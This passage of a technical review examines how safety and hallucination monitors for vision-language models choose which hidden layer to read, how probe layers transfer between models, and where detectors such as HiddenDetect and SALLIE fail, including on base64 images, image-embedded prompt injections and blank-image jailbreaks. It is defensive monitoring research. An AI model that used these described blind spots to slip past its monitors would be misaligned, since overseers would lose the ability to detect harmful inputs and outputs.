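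In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they also removed the directions that best separated harmful from safe inputs, at layer 12 for text and layer 20 for images, the layers where they report each effect. For text, removing five directions lowered refusal by 5 points, and removing more had little further effect. For images, the effect kept growing up to 50 directions, which lowered refusal by 53 points, although removing 50 random directions also lowered it by 25 points. Layer 12 is in the range that Fu and colleagues found most sensitive in the same model, so the middle-layer effect in their study may come largely from the wording of the requests.

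Merely attaching an image can also change whether a model refuses a prompt. In *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), adding a blank image to 100 harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate from 12% to 63%. A layer that affects refusal may therefore be responding to the presence of an image rather than its content.

### Whether these studies measure the same event

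They mostly don't. The table lists the event that each test detects and its depth in the decoder.

| Study | What the test detects | Model | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karamat and colleagues | Safe and unsafe inputs have different states | Qwen3-VL-4B | Early layers |
| Zhang, Qiu and colleagues | A probe can read both scene and request | Qwen3-VL-8B | 33% |
| Fu and colleagues | Refusal needs the layer | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | About 43–50% |
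| Xiao and colleagues | An added direction can trigger refusal | Qwen3-VL-8B | About 53–83% |
| Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues | The final token carries the Yes/No verdict | Three models | 56–70% |

The depths increase down the table, which is consistent with the model first encoding the content, then relating it to the request and finally choosing a response. But they can't establish that sequence because they come from different models, inputs and thresholds. The last two tests are the most alike, since both change the model's response by editing its states. Even so, a model can refuse a request that it would classify as safe, or answer one that it would classify as unsafe.

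The layer with the best safety readout can also change with the task within one model. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it was layer 22 of 36 when the model answered directly and layer 27 when it used image tools, according to *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* (2026). Researchers could test whether the verdict "No" and the first word of a refusal depend on the same layers. They would run the SSU-Bench pairs twice on the same model, once with the classification instruction and once letting the model answer the user, and swap the final token's state in both runs.

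## Choosing and testing the layer for a safety monitor

A layer taken from a published study can be the wrong one for monitoring a new model. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues applied the same verdict readout to three models, so their results show how far off such a layer can be.

### What happens when a layer number moves to another model

In Gemma-3-12B, layer 20 of 48 was the first where the final token's readout predicted the model's own verdict with an AUC above 0.9. If the engineer read layer 20 of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has 64 layers, the monitor would be reading from the first third of the network, where the AUC was only 0.44 to 0.68. It would run without an error, but its scores would be close to noise.

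Scaling by relative depth gives 20 × 64/48, or about layer 27. Qwen's readout doesn't pass 0.9 until layer 40, so the monitor would still be 13 layers too low. The table repeats this calculation for every pair of models.

| Layer taken from | Used in | Same number | Same relative depth | Layer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B (20 of 48) | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 20 | 27 | 40 |
| Gemma-3-12B (20 of 48) | InternVL3-8B | 20 | 12 | 18 |
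| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (40 of 64) | Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (40 of 64) | InternVL3-8B | No such layer | 17 or 18 | 18 |
| InternVL3-8B (18 of 28) | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 18 | 41 | 40 |
| InternVL3-8B (18 of 28) | Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 31 | 20 |

A layer chosen by relative depth transfers between Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, whose language models belong to the same family, but three models are too few to show that the family is the reason. The AUC stays high up to the last layer, so choosing a layer that is too late does less harm than choosing one that is too early. However, a late readout follows the model's own answer even when that answer is wrong, so a late layer is not a safe default.

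### A procedure for a new model

The engineer should first write down what the monitor has to detect. Given a photograph of a traffic light and the question "Can I cross now?", the monitor could detect that the light is red, that the user wants to cross, that crossing is dangerous, or that the model is about to call it safe. Each target needs its own labels. To find the neurons behind refusal, Li and colleagues kept only harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. That suits their purpose, but training a monitor on such examples would leave out dangerous requests that the model answered.

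The next step is to build pairs of inputs, such as the same street with a red and a green light, or the same photograph with a request to cross and a request to describe the scene. Without pairs, a probe can succeed by recognising the topic or style of the attacks. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) chooses its layer using pairs of harmless and malicious prompts with almost identical wording. At each layer, it measures how wide a gap a straight boundary can leave between the two groups, how tightly each group clusters, and how far apart their centres are relative to their spread. The middle layers scored best.

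Paired swaps of the image tokens, the query tokens and the final token then narrow the range of layers to test. If swapping the final token has no effect below layer 18, for example, there is little reason for a monitor of the model's verdict to read that token at layer 5.

The engineer then trains a probe at each of the three positions and at every layer. As with near-duplicate images, both members of a pair must stay on the same side of every split. The hidden states also need rescaling. Without this step, the last-layer AUC in the verdict study fell to between 0.68 and 0.89, because a few dimensions with very large variance dominated the score.

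The engineer needs to choose among these probes using data that none of them trained on, then measure the chosen probe on a third dataset. A 36-layer model with probes at three positions gives 108 candidates, and the best one's score on the selection data will overstate its performance. A layer in the middle of a broad plateau of high scores is a safer choice than an isolated peak. The engineer also has to set the alarm threshold, for instance so that at most one harmless request in a thousand triggers it.

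The finished monitor then needs testing on prompts and images unlike those used to build it. Li and colleagues provide a useful grid that pairs a harmful, a harmless and a neutral question with each of eight image conditions: no image, a blank one, random noise, a harmless photograph, a harmful picture, and harmful text in three visual styles. The blank image is worth including because its effect can go in either direction. *The Uncontrolled Variable* found that a blank image made Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuse more often, but it also reports that adding a white canvas raised the success rate of harmful requests to Pixtral-12B from 48% to 81%.

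The retest also needs unfamiliar harmless inputs, because the study of contrastive scoring found that detectors trained only on normal requests tend to treat anything new as malicious. All of this has to be repeated for every new model, and preferably for every new version of a model.

### How existing detectors choose their layers

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, choose a layer without using any safety data. They look for the layer where a picture and its caption produce the most similar states, expecting a classifier trained there to work across both kinds of input. Let $u_i$ be the average hidden state over all tokens of picture $i$, and $c_i$ the average for its caption. The score for a layer is

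$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\cos(u_i, c_i) - \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\cos(u_i, c_j)$$

The second term subtracts the similarity between mismatched pictures and captions. In Molmo-7B, the score peaked at layer 22 of 28. The same method gave layer 21 of 32 for speech in another model and layer 57 of 81 for multilingual text in Llama-3.3-70B.

A small neural network trained on layer 22 detected an average of 95.44% of harmful inputs across six benchmarks that combine an image with a question. On five benchmarks that hide harmful text in a picture by rotating, mirroring or encoding it, the average was 79.76%. The detector scored above 98% on four of these and 0.4% on the fifth, which uses base64, an encoding that turns words into a string of letters and digits. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may fail when the underlying model doesn't understand the input, which probably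 happened here.

We can learn little about false alarms from these percentages. LLavaGuard, one of the detectors used for comparison, scored 0% on the rotated and mirrored texts. That would be very unlikely if those sets contained harmless images, so they probably contain only attacks. In that case, a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. The training data had about 3,000 harmful examples and 517 harmless ones, which could bias the classifier towards flagging.

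The evidence for the choice of layer comes only from text. On four sets of toxic and harmless text, the classifier reached 73.4% at layer 57, against 68.3% at layer 75, 64.4% at layer 10 and 59.1% at the last layer. Verma and colleagues don't report a similar comparison for images, so the 95% result doesn't show that layer 22 is better than its neighbours.

In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) use the logit lens instead of a trained classifier. They collect 20 tokens associated with refusals and warnings, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "dangerous". At each layer, they compute the cosine similarity between the final token's logit-lens scores and a vector that is 1 for those 20 tokens and 0 for all others. A high value means the hidden state at that layer already leans towards a refusal.

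To choose the layers, they ran six unsafe and six safe prompts and measured the gap in this similarity between the two groups. They kept the range from the first to the last layer where the gap was larger than at the final layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, which has 32 layers, this range was layers 16 to 29. The detector sums the similarity over these layers. It reached an average AUC of 0.92 in LLaVA, 0.90 in CogVLM and 0.83 in Qwen-VL.

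The range matters. On a set of harmful instructions drawn as pictures, the AUC in LLaVA was 0.83 with the chosen layers, 0.64 with all layers and 0.50 with only the layers outside the range. But several of the six unsafe prompts seem to follow the same templates as the attacks in the test sets, so the range may work better on those attacks than on new ones.

In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) combine results from a range of layers instead of relying on one. They store the final-token states of about 65,000 labelled examples, about 20,000 of them attacks. For a new input, they find the most similar stored states at each layer and compute the share that came from attacks. They average these shares over the range and compare the result with a threshold. They chose the range and threshold on validation data, allowing at most one false alarm per thousand harmless inputs.

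The comparison of three versions of the detector tests which settings carry over between models. The first version uses the same settings for every model. The second resets only the threshold for each model, and the third retunes every setting, including the layer range. The scores are F1 for attacks delivered through images.

| Model | Layers | Best range, text | Best range, images | F1, shared settings | F1, new threshold | F1, all settings new |
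|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 0–16 | 17–33 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 32 | 0–15 | 8–15 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 24 | 12–23 | 18–23 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Not searched | – | – | 0.68 | 0.98 | – |

The best evidence that something transfers between models is Gemma-4-E2B's rise from 0.68 to 0.98, because Azov and colleagues hadn't used that model to choose the shared settings. But the shared range for images runs from 25% of the way through the network to the end, which is wide enough to include a useful layer in most models. In Gemma-3-4B, a new threshold didn't help and the detector improved only after a full search, while in SmolVLM2 nothing worked well.

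The false-alarm target didn't carry over to new data either. With all settings chosen for Phi-3.5, the detector flagged 11% of harmless test images, about a hundred times the rate allowed in validation. The version with only a new threshold flagged none of 460, which is encouraging but still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.8%, or 8,000 false alarms per million harmless images.

The detector could also gain some of its score by distinguishing types of image, because the harmless test images came mostly from general question-answering sets, while many of the attacks were pictures of written text.

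Azov and colleagues also retested HiddenDetect, which had an F1 of 0.11 on image attacks. It missed all the FigStep attacks, which draw harmful instructions as pictures, although Jiang and colleagues had reported an AUC of 0.85 on attacks from the same source. One reason may be the strict threshold of one false alarm per thousand. AUC averages over all thresholds, so a detector can rank inputs fairly well and still be unusable at that one. HiddenDetect also missed 91% of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a picture to make the model ignore its user or developer. A model that obeys such an instruction is unlikely to be preparing a refusal, so a vocabulary of refusal words is a poor way to detect it.

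### Predicting hallucination before the first word

Other monitors try to predict whether a model will describe something that isn't in the picture. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight models, using 10,000 questions from six benchmarks. GPT-4 labelled each answer as hallucinated or not. The probes read the states from the last image token and from the last text token, at five depths, before the model had generated anything. The table gives the AUC for the last text token at four of those depths.

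| Model | First | Half | Three quarters | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.717 | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.935 |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 0.500 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.504 | 0.906 | 0.927 | 0.901 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.768 | 0.937 | 0.935 | 0.919 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.861 | 0.879 | 0.922 | 0.915 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 0.862 | 0.926 | 0.918 | 0.896 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.863 | 0.907 | 0.931 | 0.903 |
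| FastVLM-7B | 0.672 | 0.614 | 0.648 | 0.614 |

The best depth differs by model. It is the last layer in Gemma-3, the halfway point in Molmo and Llama-3.2-Vision, and three quarters of the way through in the others except FastVLM, which did best with the last image token at half depth, at 0.709. Many of the differences between depths are tiny, however. The validation set had 2,000 questions, and roughly one answer in ten was hallucinated, so a gap of 0.01 could easily be chance. The paper describes no separate test set, so each model's best score is the highest of eleven probes, measured on the same data used to choose among them. The more reliable finding is that seven of the eight models scored about 0.88 or more at every depth from the middle upwards.

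The probes may partly recognise difficult kinds of question. In Qwen2.5-VL, Llama-3.2-Vision and Phi-4, the AUC was already about 0.86 at the first depth, where the last text token can hardly contain much information from the image. The hallucination rate varied from about 6% to 47% between subject areas, so identifying the area helps predict hallucinations. Within single areas the average AUC was lower, at 0.69 for questions about people, places and general knowledge, and 0.46, no better than guessing, for questions about video sequences.

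One way to check for this is to change a question's wording while keeping its intent and the picture the same. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times. They looked for groups where the model's answer seemed to ignore the picture under one wording but not another, which they judged by asking the question with and without the image. A linear probe on Qwen3-VL-32B told the two kinds of response apart with 72.0% accuracy on questions about medical scans, but only 57.8% and 57.2% on two sets of multiple-choice questions, where guessing the kind of response gives 50%.

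A probe that used the difference between the two matched responses did far better, reaching 96.0% on the medical scans. A deployed monitor can't compute this difference because it receives one request with no matched partner. The probes also used states from the finished response, so the result doesn't show how early a monitor could give a warning.

*Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes a probe that learns how to weight all layers, which avoids choosing a single one. The probe runs on finished outputs. *HALMES* (2026) uses a small network to estimate the risk just before each noun in the reply, from the attention patterns of the preceding tokens. Repeated estimates suit long descriptions better than a single reading before the first word.

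### How the failures show up

A monitor that repeats the model's errors can still have an excellent overall score. Suppose that a model recognises 80 of 100 dangerous requests, and that a monitor agrees with the model's verdict on 95% of the requests it recognises and 95% of those it misses. The monitor then flags 76 of the 80 that the model caught and one of the 20 that it missed, so it detects 77% of the dangerous requests but adds only one to those the model had already caught. The engineer should therefore report the monitor's hit rate separately for inputs that the model misjudged. If that rate is low, a probe for the red light itself, read from the image tokens and combined with a probe for the request, has a better chance of helping.

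A monitor on the final token can also miss content that never reached that token, such as a malicious instruction in the picture that is irrelevant to the user's question. In Gemma-3-4B, the final-token version of SALLIE missed all 140 attacks from Astra, a set of malicious instructions that Azov and colleagues drew as pictures. When they averaged the states of all input tokens instead, the detector caught 76% of the attacks, but it became unusable for text, where it flagged over 80% of harmless inputs. In Phi-3.5, the final-token version caught all 140 attacks, so the position that works depends on the model.

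The instructions may still have reached Gemma's final token, but with a signal too weak to pass the high threshold for images. Comparing the AUC of probes at the image tokens and at the final token, on that one type of attack, would distinguish a weak signal from an absent one. It would also have exposed the problem, which isn't visible in the overall F1 of 0.83 on images.

Prompt changes cause a less obvious failure. Listing the possible answers can move recognition from the direct to the text-mediated pathway, so content that a probe used to find at the final token may still be in the query tokens at the same layer. The probe's score then drops at the monitored position but holds at another position or a higher layer. The verdict readout was fairly stable when the prompt changed. Its AUC passed 0.9 at layers at most two apart in the text and image pairs, which used differently worded instructions.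 But both instructions asked for "Yes" or "No", which users of a deployed model don't do. The engineer should therefore rerun the swaps and the probes with the prompts that the product will actually use. Keeping probes at several positions adds little delay, since each of Kogilathota and colleagues' probes took 10 to 15 milliseconds, less than 1% of the time needed to generate a 100-token reply.

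Probes trained on text often transfer badly to images. *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures how far adding an image moves the hidden states along a refusal direction found with text prompts and links this shift to a weaker separation between safe and unsafe requests. Jiang and colleagues found that the refusal signal peaked at later layers when the attack came with a generated image. In Gemma-3-4B, SALLIE's best layers for text and for images don't overlap, so an engineer who chose layers using text would have monitored the wrong half of the network for images.

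The usual test images can hide this failure. Many visual attacks are pictures of written instructions, and a model that reads them may react much as it does to typed text. Li and colleagues asked ten models for the steps of an activity shown in an image. Refusal rates ranged from 61% to 100% across models when the image showed harmful text, but from 10% to 93% when it showed a harmful scene. Xiao and colleagues kept an unsafe image fixed and changed only the wording of the request. The states separated along the refusal direction according to that wording. A monitor that relies on this direction may therefore pass a test on pictures of text and still miss a photograph of spoiled food with a polite question about how to serve it. The test set needs photographs with no writing in them, paired with requests that sound harmless.
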